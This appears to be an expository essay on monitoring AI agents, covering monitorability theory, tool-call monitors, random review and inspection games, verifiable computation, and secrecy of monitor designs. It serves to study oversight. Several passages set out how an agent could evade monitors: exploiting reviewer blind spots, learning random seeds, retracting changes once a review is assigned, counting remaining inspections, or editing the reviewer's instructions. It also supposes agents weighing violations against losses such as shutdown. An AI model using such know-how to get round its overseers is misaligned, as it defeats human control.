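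Timing is another part of the reason. A monitor can avoid prediction only if it can still prevent the harm when the violation becomes visible. For example, a service might lend a resource to one program at a time and be unable to take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next program. A program may give this signal only if it will never use the resource again. To block a false signal, the monitor would have to predict what the program will do later, which is the halting problem again. If the monitor waits until the program uses the resource a second time, it recognises the violation, but another program may already be using the resource.

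Amer and colleagues describe a run as a sequence of actions and a rule as a set of forbidden sequences, where every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. Before each action, the monitor must decide whether adding that action to the sequence so far would produce a forbidden one. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable.

An algorithm that decides whether a sequence is forbidden can serve as an exact monitor. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide whether a sequence is forbidden by feeding it to the monitor one action at a time. The sequence is forbidden if the monitor stops an action, and permitted if it lets them all through. If the set of forbidden sequences is undecidable, every sound monitor must therefore stop infinitely many permitted sequences, and every monitor without false alarms must let infinitely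 many forbidden ones finish.

A finite list of forbidden actions meets this criterion, because anyone can check a sequence for actions on the list. The rule "never perform any of these actions" therefore has an exact monitor, although no pre-run check for it is exact.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reaches a closely related result for monitors that evaluate an AI agent's tool calls. In one example, an assistant may transfer money up to a daily limit for each recipient, but must send nothing after the user withdraws permission. The monitor can enforce both rules exactly by tracking each recipient's daily total and whether the user has withdrawn permission.

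Ray also shows that a monitor can enforce fewer rules when actions are irreversible. Suppose a rule requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A monitor could enforce this if it could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived. It can't if it must release or block each payment at once, because it can't recall a payment it has released, and blocking one would wrongly stop an agent that was about to confirm.

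### Testing the assumptions

The guarantee for a list of forbidden actions holds only if the list is complete, every action passes through the monitor, the monitor can stop each action in time, and nobody can tamper with the monitor. These assumptions are about the system around the monitor, so the theorem can't establish them.

It is hard to list every action the monitor should stop. Schneider's rule about reading and sending works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and he warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. A company's payment rule also has to cover refunds and card charges, not just bank transfers. A designer can instead list the permitted actions and refuse everything else. A forgotten item then causes a false alarm instead of a miss, and someone will probably complain about it.

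Developers already build monitors like this for AI agents. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python functions that check the arguments of each tool call against the state of a database. In its tests, blocking forbidden changes could also raise the share of tasks the agent completed, because some wrong changes would have made the task impossible to finish. This benefit comes from stopping mistakes, so it doesn't depend on the agent having bad intentions.

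*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into monitors that take their facts from tool call results instead of the agent's own statements. In one test with ten airline rules, 359 of the 413 data changes made by an unmonitored agent broke the policy (86.9%), compared with 2 of 28 when the agent was monitored (7.1%). An independent, handwritten checker counted the violations, so the remaining two show that its rules and the monitor's did not fully agree. With only 28 changes, the true violation rate could plausibly be from 2% to 23%. The monitor also refused 250 attempts, so the low violation rate doesn't by itself show that the agent was still useful.

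Rules written in ordinary language add another possible source of error, because something has to connect their terms to the agent's data. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates a policy function and verifies it before use, but in its experiments a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data. The verification doesn't check whether the model extracted those inputs correctly.

The requirement that every action pass through the monitor is old. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* credit Anderson's 1972 work with the idea of a *reference monitor*, which takes control at every relevant event, blocks events that would break the rule, and is protected from subversion. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish between a monitor that cannot observe an event and one that lacks computing power. A more powerful monitor may succeed in the second case, but no monitor can enforce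 the rule if nothing reports the critical event to it.

Full observation is harder in systems with several agents. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and writes a summary, and a second agent uses the summary in an email to a supplier. A monitor that applied the rule about reading and sending to each agent separately would miss the violation, because the agent that sent the email never read the file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which records the events each action depends on, including other agents' events, and lets developers write rules about the whole chain.

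A monitor may see an action and still be unable to prevent it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, though this does little for the person waiting. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, and gives exact conditions for when a rule is enforceable in a system with both.

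Finally, the agent must not be able to change the monitor. Full access lets the agent read and copy the monitor's code but not edit it. Schneider requires that the program be unable to write to the monitor's rules or its record of the current state. He also considers the common shortcut of saving time by forwarding only relevant events to the monitor. The filter that selects these events then needs the same protection, because a program could defeat the monitor by corrupting the filter.

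A developer can insert the monitor's checks into the program being monitored. Schneider describes two prototypes that did this for compiled code. They added variables that only the inserted code could use and checks that the program could not bypass. The developer then has to trust the tool that inserts the checks.

In the opening case, the code reviewer's instructions are in the coding agent's own repository. If the agent could change those instructions, that would weaken any monitor, even an exact one, which would not be weakened by the agent only reading them. To use such a reviewer as a barrier, a company would have to keep the instructions where the agent couldn't edit them, or have a person approve every change.

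### When the harm is in the content

The payment monitor guarantees only that the director signed every payment. It doesn't check whether the agent described the invoice accurately, so a misleading description could lead the director to sign a fraudulent payment that still complies with the rule.

Cohen's compiler example showed that a monitor has no advantage over a pre-run check when the forbidden act is delivering a certain kind of text, because the monitor still has to judge the text. This matters for a coding agent, whose main output is programs that will run later. A monitor can guarantee that no change enters the product without approval, but determining whether the new code will do harm still requires predicting what it will do.

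However, Amer and colleagues point out that the monitor can sometimes wait until after delivery to act. If the harm consists of a later action by whatever receives the text, a monitor that also watches the recipient can stop that action. For example, if a program written by the agent tries to delete the customer database, a monitor on the company's live system can block the deletion without anyone having read the program.

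Stopping actions doesn't work if the recipient of a message is a person whose decisions no monitor controls. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can identify which messages are harmful when the recipient is idealised, meaning that it carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They stress that people aren't like this, so the proof doesn't apply to persuading people.

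Most rules about content therefore rely on a judge that makes errors. Ray's third rule forbids the assistant from emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, and Ray treats the judge as a classifier with a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. For any given information and mix of cases, each tolerated miss rate has a lowest achievable false-alarm rate. Combining classifiers that use the same information cannot lower it further, but more informative evidence may.

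Ray adds that error rates measured on recordings of an unmonitored agent may not predict how the monitor will perform in use, because the agent may propose different actions once the monitor starts blocking them. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the monitor, for example when it looks for another way to finish its task.

Information can also leave a system without any message that a monitor could judge. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the *confinement problem*, which is how to let a program work on confidential data while ensuring it can't pass the data to anyone else. The problem is hard because almost anything an outsider can observe about a program, such as its running time, might convey information. Amer and colleagues cite research on confinement as a reason to test the assumption that a monitor observes everything relevant. They add that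 this research doesn't show every method of confinement must fail.

Developers can still protect secrets, even though secrecy is not a safety property, by enforcing a stricter rule that is one. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks do this. For example, a monitor can block every message the program tries to send after it reads a file. This keeps later messages from revealing the file's contents, but it also blocks all the harmless ones.

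Hamlen and colleagues describe another approach, in which a tool rewrites the program before it runs. Suppose a program must not behave differently because a certain secret file exists. A monitor that watches the program's actions can't enforce this rule, because it would have to compare the run with what would have happened without the file. But a tool can alter the program so that any directory listing it receives omits the file. This doesn't affect programs that would have ignored the file, and it prevents the others from reacting to it, so nobody has to determine which kind a program is. For the same reason, it helps to give an AI agent only the data its task requires, since the agent can't reveal data it hasn't received.

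### Accepting only what is provably safe

If a monitor can't stop an action in time, the developer may have to decide before the program runs whether to allow it. A pre-run check can still reject every unsafe program if it is allowed to reject some safe ones too. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that programs must eventually stop, which no pre-run check can apply exactly. A check that accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps would never accept one that runs forever, but it would reject a safe program that needs 101 steps.

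Pérez-Acle states precisely when this kind of compromise works. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the set of programs that the check is obliged to accept, and A the set that it actually accepts. The check meets its obligations and accepts nothing unsafe if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. A check that always finishes can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the check may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. The developer's task is then to choose obligations modest enough to leave room for such a set. If O includes every safe program, A has to equal P, and the impossibility returns.

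The eBPF verifier, which protects the Linux kernel, is a check of this kind. It rejects some safe programs, and programmers have to rewrite those in a form it can analyse.

An execution budget, such as Ethereum's limit on each transaction, handles a different risk, which is that a program will run for too long. The counter that enforces the budget is an exact runtime monitor for the rule "run for at most T steps", so nobody has to predict how long a program will take. But the system also cuts off legitimate computations that need more than the budget.

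*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997, requires a program's supplier to include a proof that the program follows the rule. The recipient checks the proof mechanically before running the program. If the proof is correct, the program can't break the rule, so it needs no monitor for that rule while it runs. People originally had to write the proofs by hand. Schneider reports that compilers could later produce them automatically for certain rules, if the programmer used a high-level language that restricts how programs handle data. He also points to a method for determining what a proof must show for any rule that a monitor like his can express.

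Like the payment monitor, a sound proof checker can be public. An agent with full access can test as many proofs as it likes, but no correct proof exists for a program that breaks the rule. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent found the proof or how much more computing power it has than the checker. Knowing the checker mainly helps an honest agent write programs that are easy to prove safe. But the proof covers only the written rule, and only if that rule describes the machine accurately. Some safe programs, including the one Pérez-Acle constructs from the checker's own code, also have no proof the checker would accept.

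Some conservative checks reject more safe programs than others. Pérez-Acle's crude check for the forbidden action accepted a smaller share of the safe systems as the systems grew, and his equally simple check for the secrecy rule rejected even more. He tested both on every possible system of each size, including more than five million with five states.

| Rule | Simple check accepts a system only if | Compliant systems accepted, three states | Compliant systems accepted, five states |
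|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | The action appears nowhere in it | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | It contains no instruction to publish | 35.3% | 10.9% |

The figure fell from 71.9% to 47.3% because a system with more parts is more likely to contain the forbidden action somewhere, even if it never reaches that part. A company that rejected every program containing a command to delete files would have a similar problem, since large programs often need to delete some. For the rule about answering requests, the simple check accepted only systems without loops, and it was exact.

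Methods that give a verdict only when they have proof do much better. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions that his set-up allowed, and applied such methods to them. The methods settled whether the program ever performs the forbidden action in 98.2% of cases, and were never wrong. For the secrecy rule, they settled only 42.6% of the cases in which he could establish the right answer. Real programs are vastly longer, so neither figure predicts how well a check would work on an AI agent's code, but the gap suggests that developers will find some rules much harder to certify than others.

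A developer can still run programs that the check can't clear under a monitor, if the rule is a list of forbidden actions and the monitor can stop those actions in time. Programs with proofs can run without the monitor. If nobody can stop or undo a forbidden action once the program has started, rejecting the uncleared program may be the only sound choice.

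## Random checks: knowing the rule without knowing the draw

The payment monitor can test every payment, because checking a signature takes almost no time. Carefully reviewing a thousand-line code change takes much longer, and few developers can review everything their agents do that carefully. They can review a random selection instead. An agent with full access can read how the monitor selects actions, but it can't predict whether its next action will be selected.

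Random choices protect the monitor here because the agent has to act before it learns the outcome. Even with random choices, the theorem that no check is right about every program still applies.

### Coin flips and undecidable questions

Cohen's contradictory virus works only if its copy of the detector reaches the same verdict as the original. If the detector makes random choices, the two verdicts may differ, so the virus may fail to contradict the original. A randomised check might therefore be right about every program with high probability.

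Pérez-Acle proves that this is impossible for undecidable rules. Suppose a randomised check gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every program. An algorithm that flips no coins could then find the right verdict on any program as follows:

1. For s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, list all 2^s possible sequences of s coin flips.
2. Run the check for s steps with each sequence, and work out the share of sequences that have led to "permitted" and the share that have led to "forbidden".
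3. As soon as one share exceeds 1/2, return that verdict.

The share for the right verdict approaches a limit of at least 2/3 as s grows, so it eventually passes 1/2. The share for the wrong verdict never exceeds 1/3. The algorithm would therefore always finish with the right verdict, which is impossible if the rule is undecidable. It would be too slow to use, since 1,000 flips already mean 2^1000 runs, but its speed doesn't affect the proof.

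Amer and colleagues prove a related result about randomised filters that always finish, whatever the outcomes of their coin flips. If the rule is undecidable and the model can produce any text, every such filter is wrong with probability at least 1/2 on some text. The filter uses only finitely many flips on a given text, so an algorithm can calculate the exact probability that it blocks that text. If the filter were wrong with probability below 1/2 on every text, an algorithm could apply the rule exactly by blocking only the texts that the filter blocks with probability above 1/2, which is impossible for an undecidable rule. A filter that ignored the text and flipped one fair coin would be wrong with probability 1/2 on every text, so no filter of this kind has a lower worst-case error rate than a coin flip.

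Randomness doesn't help a sound check either. Pérez-Acle considers a check that must never clear a forbidden program and must clear each obligatory program with some positive probability, however small. Any run that clears a program uses finitely many coin flips, so a deterministic check could find that run by trying every finite sequence of flips. Therefore, if the check may run forever on some programs, a randomised one exists only when a deterministic one does.

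### Noisy verdicts and hidden choices

An agent with full access can in principle do the same calculation as Amer and colleagues and find out how likely the monitor is to block each action. Adding noise to a fixed decision rule is therefore fairly ineffective. Suppose a monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks scores above 50. To make the verdicts harder to predict, the developer adds a random amount between −5 and 5 to each score. The agent can no longer be sure about an action that scores 48, but an action that scores 30 still passes every time. Only scores between 45 and 55, a tenth of the scale, have uncertain verdicts. More noise would widen that range, but the monitor would then block more harmless actions and let through more blatantly forbidden ones.

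If the monitor sends one action in eight to a careful reviewer, picking without regard to content and hiding its picks from the agent, every action has the same chance of review. The agent can't lower that chance by choosing a different action, even if it knows the probability exactly.

However, random selection hides only which actions the reviewer will examine. If the reviewer always misses some kind of forbidden action and the agent knows which kind, the agent can take such an action without being caught, even when it is selected for review.

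### How much review is enough

Suppose an agent gains 1 from a forbidden action that nobody notices and loses 9 if the reviewer catches it, and that a review catches a forbidden action 80% of the time. If the developer reviews a share p of all actions, the chance of a catch is 0.8p. The agent's average gain from a forbidden action is then

(1 − 0.8p) × 1 − 0.8p × 9 = 1 − 8p.

This is negative if p is more than 1/8, so the developer has to review more than 12.5% of actions to make violations a losing bet. In general, with a gain g, a loss l and a catch rate d, the share must exceed

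g / (d(g + l)).

The answer depends heavily on how much the agent stands to lose.

| Loss if caught, for a gain of 1 | The developer must review more than |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1.25% of actions |
| 9 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 31.25% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 0 | No share is enough |

The catch rate matters just as much, and an agent that knows the reviewer's weaknesses can choose a kind of action that the reviewer catches far less often than the average of 80%. If the reviewer catches that kind only 10% of the time, even reviewing every action won't deter an agent with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9.

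### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s as *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party keeps to rules it has an incentive to break. The first came from arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items should choose them. The items could be weapons from an assembly line, or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

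One question in this literature is whether the inspector should announce the inspection rule in advance. For the agent in the previous example, suppose that the developer loses 1 for each review and 100 for each undetected violation, and that a violation does no damage if the reviewer catches it.

If neither side commits to anything, no outcome in which the agent always complies is stable, because the developer would save money by stopping the reviews and the agent would then do better by breaking the rule. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The developer reviews 12.5% of actions, which leaves the agent indifferent between complying and breaking the rule. The agent breaks the rule in a share q of its actions, where q makes the developer indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing. Reviewing an action costs the developer 1 + 20q on average, including the cost of violations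 the review misses, and not reviewing it costs 100q. These are equal when q is 1/80, or 1.25%, and the developer then loses an average of 1.25 per action.

If the developer instead publicly commits to reviewing slightly more than 12.5% of actions, the agent does best by complying every time. The developer's only loss then comes from reviewing, at about 0.125 per action. Announcing the rule has reduced its losses by a factor of ten. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that a player who commits to a random strategy that the other player can see does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game in which both choose at once. Their *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) extends the analysis to a wider class of games.

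The commitment has to be credible, because once violations stop, the developer will be tempted to cut back on reviews. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel or a similar device so that the other party can verify the probability of an inspection. Full access could let an AI agent verify the review rate in the same way, by reading the code that selects actions for review.

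### Quotas that the agent can count

Dresher's inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other party can count how many are left. Von Stengel worked out the best strategy for a general version of this game. Each inspection catches any violation in progress, and a caught violation costs the violator b times what it would have gained. With n periods and m inspections left, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

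p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m−i) for i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. This probability doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector can follow the strategy without knowing what happened in the periods without an inspection.

Suppose a reviewer has time for one review in two days, the agent wants to break the rule once, and b is 9. Then s(1, 0) = 1 and s(2, 1) = 9 + 2 = 11, so the reviewer should use the review on the first day with probability 1/11. The probability is low because using the review on the first day leaves no review for the second day, and the agent will know it. If the agent breaks the rule on the first day, it gains 1 with probability 10/11 and loses 9 with probability 1/11, an average gain of 1/11. If it waits and breaks the rule on the second day only if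 the review has been used, it also gains 1/11 on average. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to this strategy, the other party complies while inspections remain and breaks the rule once they run out.

A developer can avoid this problem by drawing separately for each action, so that past reviews give the agent no information about later ones. If the reviewer flips a coin each day, there is still one review in two days on average, but the agent loses 4 on average from breaking the rule on either day. However, the number of reviews varies, so the developer needs some spare reviewing time.

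### Something to lose, and more than one act

These calculations assume that the agent has something to lose. A smuggler might lose freedom or a business, but what an AI agent can lose depends on its aims. A developer who catches an agent can shut it down, retrain it or restrict it, which is a loss if the agent's aims depend on continuing to operate as it is. An agent that expects the developer to replace it next week may have almost nothing to lose, which puts it in the last row of the table. Nobody knows how to measure values such as 1 and 9 in a model, so a developer can't calculate the required review rate with much confidence. Deterrence also doesn't prevent mistakes, because an agent that doesn't know it is breaking a rule has no reason to hold back.

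Reviews still catch some of the violations they fail to deter, and the chance of catching an agent rises with the number of forbidden acts it needs. If reviews cover 12.5% of acts and catch 80% of the violations they cover, each forbidden act has a 10% chance of discovery.

| Forbidden acts | Chance that the reviewer catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
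| 44 | 99% |

The figures in the table depend on the reviewer's errors being independent from one act to the next, which they may not be if the agent repeats the same kind of act. Suppose instead that the reviewer always recognises 80% of the kinds of forbidden act and never recognises the other 20%. The chance of catching an agent that repeats one randomly chosen kind of act 20 times then falls from 88% to 74%, and it cannot exceed 80% however often the agent acts.

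Random review is therefore well suited to harm that builds up over many steps. Von Stengel gives the example of a country that diverts a little nuclear material at a time and gets its greatest reward when it has enough for a bomb. An inspector has many chances to discover this. But if an agent can do all the damage in one act, such as deleting a company's only backups, a 10% chance of discovery leaves it a 90% chance of success. Review also prevents the damage only if it happens before the act takes effect. The developer therefore has to check every such act in advance.

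### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

The review rate doesn't have to be the same for all actions. Los Angeles International Airport applied this idea with a system called ARMOR, described in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009). The airport police didn't have enough officers to watch every road and terminal all the time, and attackers could observe the patrols before choosing a target. In August 2007, the police began using ARMOR to decide when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November, they extended it to dog patrols in the terminals.

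ARMOR treats the problem as a game in which the police first commit to a probability for each possible set of checkpoints. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the checkpoints will be on a given day, and picks the target that offers the best prospects. The software finds the probabilities that give the police the best result against this response. It gives more protection to targets where an attack would do more harm, and accounts for the different kinds of attacker the police may face, from petty criminals to terrorists.

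*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved it between locations in a repeating order. Anyone who watched for long enough could predict the next location. The news media could report on ARMOR without making it less effective, because its design already assumed that attackers knew the probabilities.

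It is harder to establish how much safer the airport became. In the mathematical model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that chose among terminals with equal probability, but that result depends on estimates from expert interviews of how much each target is worth to each side. In laboratory experiments, people played a game about stealing treasure from pirates, and ARMOR's schedules did better than equal probabilities in every condition tested, but the players were not real attackers. At the airport itself, police found firearms in seven stops in January 2009, but they had also received more money and set up more checkpoints than before. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence generally can't be measured directly, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen.

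### Checking a calculation with a secret draw

The airport police accept that they will miss some attackers. In some mathematical settings, though, a secret draw can make the chance of a miss as small as the checker likes, even if the party being checked has far more computing power. The standard example is a fast way to check a matrix product, which Rūsiņš Freivalds found in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is the main operation in running a neural network.

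Suppose A and B are square matrices with n rows and n columns, and somebody claims that their product is C. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes a number of steps proportional to n³. Freivalds' check works as follows:

1. Draw a list r of n random bits, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two results are the same, and reject it otherwise.

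Each step multiplies a matrix by a single list, which takes only about n² operations. A correct C always passes. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) shows that a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. If C has an error in column j, all the possible lists can be paired so that the two lists in each pair differ only in position j. Changing that one bit changes the difference between the two results, so the results can match for at most one list in each pair. At least half of all lists therefore reveal the error.

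For example, take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], and a false claim that C = [19 22; 43 51],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry should be 50. The lists (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't, because they leave out the second column.

The verifier can repeat the check with new draws and accept C only if it passes every time. After k trials, a wrong C gets through with probability at most (1/2)^k, as *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) points out. For 20 trials, this is less than one in a million. With n = 10,000, these trials take around 6 billion steps, compared with about a trillion for the full multiplication. Drawing the numbers in r from a larger range reduces the error faster. According to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking language-model computations that somebody else has run, a wrong C passes a single trial with probability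 at most 1/q if the arithmetic uses a finite number system with q elements. *Maverick* also notes that the method saves no work for multiplying a matrix by a single list, because the check then takes about as long as the multiplication.

*Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) reports that researchers had tried hard to find an equally fast check without random draws and had only partly succeeded. The random check doesn't conflict with the undecidability results, since anyone could settle the question by doing the multiplication, though much more slowly.

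### Interactive proofs

An *interactive proof* applies the same idea to a much wider range of questions. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little computing power that a claim is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and any prover must have at most a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

In a well-known illustration, a prover claims that two balls have different colours, but the balls look identical to the verifier, who is colour-blind. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. The test works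 even if the prover knows the whole procedure, as long as they can't see whether the verifier swaps the balls.

In the case of computations, the prover might claim that a certain sum with 2^100 terms has a certain value. No verifier could add up that many terms. But suppose that each term is the value of one formula with 100 variables, each set to 0 or 1, and that the formula is a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 3. The verifier can then check the sum in 100 rounds, each of which deals with one variable:

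1. The prover sends a polynomial in that variable, which is supposed to be the sum over all the variables that remain.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim.
3. The verifier draws a random number r from a finite number system with about a million elements, and puts it in place of the variable.
4. The polynomial's value at r becomes the claim for the next round.

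If the current claim is false, the prover can pass step 2 only by sending a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 3 have the same value at no more than three points, so the next claim will also be false unless r is one of those points. The chance of this is about three in a million per round, or at most about 0.03% over all 100 rounds. After the last round, every variable has a value, so the verifier can check the final claim by evaluating the formula once.

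The verifier can announce each r once the prover has sent the polynomial, but it must not reveal r before then. A prover who knew r in advance could send a wrong polynomial with the right value at r.

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that every yes-or-no question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. This includes questions about what a program with limited memory will do on a given input. For some programs, an exact check before the run must take about as many steps as the program's time limit, but a verifier that tolerates a tiny chance of error can do far less work if the agent supplies the proof.

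This isn't yet a practical way to supervise an agent's code. The prover may need much more computing power than running the program would. The claim has to be a precise statement about a particular computation, so "this program opens the safe within T steps" would qualify but "this program is harmful" would not. If the agent can't prove that a safe program is safe, the monitor has to reject the program or check it another way.

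### When the draws leak

These guarantees disappear if the other party learns the draw before committing. In the matrix example, someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. More trials would not help if those draws had leaked too. For matrices with more than 20 columns, some wrong C will pass all 20 trials, whichever 20 draws are known in advance.

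Draws can leak even if nobody writes them down. Computers usually generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the program can reproduce the numbers that follow. This is presumably how programs defeated Pérez-Acle's coin-flipping check. Random checks also require that the agent can't take back its action after the monitor makes its draw. If a coding agent can withdraw a change after seeing that a reviewer has been assigned to it, the check works no better than if the developer had announced the draw in advance.

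Agents will often find out afterwards whether the monitor inspected an action, for example from a reviewer's comments. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies how much harm this knowledge does. In its model, an adversary submits items one at a time, and the sampler keeps each with a fixed probability. The adversary sees the current sample before choosing the next item, and tries to make the sample unrepresentative of everything it submitted.

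In one case the adversary succeeds completely. It submits numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5. If the sampler keeps a number, the adversary narrows its range to the upper half, and otherwise to the lower half. It then submits the midpoint of the new range. Every new number is therefore larger than all those in the sample and smaller than all those outside it. At the end, the sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers submitted, so its median is far from the true median, even though the adversary chose each number before learning whether the sampler would keep it.

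The adversary can't keep this up for long with ordinary data. Each round halves the range, so a stream of 1,000 items could require numbers with about 1,000 binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a larger sample is enough to defeat any adversary of this kind. Suppose the developer wants to use the sample to estimate the shares of the stream that fall into each of N different categories, which may overlap. For a sample of fixed size, all the estimates will be within ε of the true shares with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample contains at least

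2 × (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

items. To be 99% sure of errors below five percentage points, about 4,200 items are enough for a single category and about 15,300 for a million categories. These numbers hold for any strategy, even if the adversary has unlimited computing power.

Calculating deterrence doesn't require a larger sample. If the monitor makes a separate draw for each action, the next action has the same chance of review whatever the agent has learned about earlier ones. But an adaptive agent can distort a developer's estimate of its overall behaviour if that estimate comes from a small sample.

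A monitor that watches thousands of agents may not be able to store all their actions. It may instead keep a *sketch*, a small random summary that it updates after every action. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a famous sketch that estimates the sum of the squares of many counts but stores only one running total. It multiplies each count by a random sign, +1 or −1, adds up the results, and squares the total. The estimate is right on average if the signs are independent of the counts. But suppose there are 100 counts, each 1 or −1, so the correct answer is 100. If someone who knows the signs makes every count equal to its own sign, the total is 100 and the estimate is 10,000.

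The same dependence can arise by accident. Woodruff and Zhou give the example of a network that reroutes traffic when its sketch indicates something suspicious. The new traffic then depends on the old estimates, and so indirectly on the random signs. If an adversary sees only the estimates, several methods can keep them accurate. One is to change the published estimate rarely, so that it reveals little about the signs. Another is differential privacy, which adds a carefully chosen amount of noise to the output. Unlike in the example with suspicion scores, noise helps here because there is a secret draw to hide.

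These methods fail completely if the adversary can see the sketch itself. Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022), in *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*, asked what remains possible in that case. Each round of their model has three steps:

1. The adversary chooses the next item, knowing everything the algorithm has stored and every random choice it has made so far.
2. The algorithm makes fresh random choices, updates its memory and gives an answer.
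3. The adversary sees the answer, the memory and the new random choices.

The algorithm has no lasting secrets, but the adversary still has to choose each item before the next random draw, and for some tasks that is enough protection. Ajtai and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that finds every item that makes up more than a given share of a stream. The part of its memory that depends on the stream's length m grows with log log m, whereas a standard method without random choices needs memory that grows with log m. For a stream of 2^60 items, log m is 60 and log log m is about 6. The randomised algorithm succeeds with probability at least 3/4, while the standard method always succeeds.

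Other tasks become much harder. The famous sketch needs very little memory when its signs are secret. Ajtai and colleagues prove that against an adversary with unlimited computing power who can see the algorithm's memory, even a rough estimate of the same sum requires memory proportional to the number of different items that could appear. A monitor facing such an adversary saves little memory by keeping a summary instead of the full counts.

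If the adversary's computing power is limited, cryptography can partly make up for the lost secrecy. For instance, an algorithm by Ajtai and colleagues roughly estimates how many different items are present in a stream with additions and deletions, using much less memory than a full list would need. The adversary could ruin the estimate only by solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this problem is too hard to solve in practice, but nobody has proved it.

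## Secret monitors and how long they stay secret

A developer can publish everything about a random check except its draws. Some developers may want to hide more, such as the monitor's rules, thresholds and underlying model. Cryptographers have long considered a secret design weaker protection than a secret key, and their reasons also apply to monitors.

### Designs and keys

One of Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 requirements for military ciphers was that the system should not depend on secrecy, so that it would do no harm if the enemy stole it (quoted in Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened this to "the enemy knows the system", which leaves the key as the only secret (cited in Pavlovic, 2011, *Gaming security by obscurity*).

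Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates the difference with a toy cipher that numbers the letters in order, starting from 1 or some other number. The replacement rule is the design and the starting number is the key. Anyone who knows the design can find the key in at most 26 tries. A modern key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer that tested 10^18 of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. We can therefore measure the key's strength, as long as nobody finds a shortcut. If the key leaks, its owner can quickly generate a new one.

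A monitor's design rarely has these advantages. Nobody can count the designs a developer might have chosen or say how likely an agent is to guess the right one. Everyone who worked on the monitor knows something about it. If the design leaks, building a replacement may take months, and the replacement will probably resemble the original.

Programs are also harder to hide than keys, which Pavlovic admits is puzzling, since a computer stores both as strings of bits. He argues that encrypted data only has to stay secret, while a disguised program also has to run. He cites a proof that some programs can't be disguised at all, because anyone with a working version can recover the original code. This matters if the agent has a disguised copy of the monitor. But if the monitor runs on the developer's servers, the agent has to learn about it from documents, leaks and the monitor's verdicts.

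### The case for obscurity

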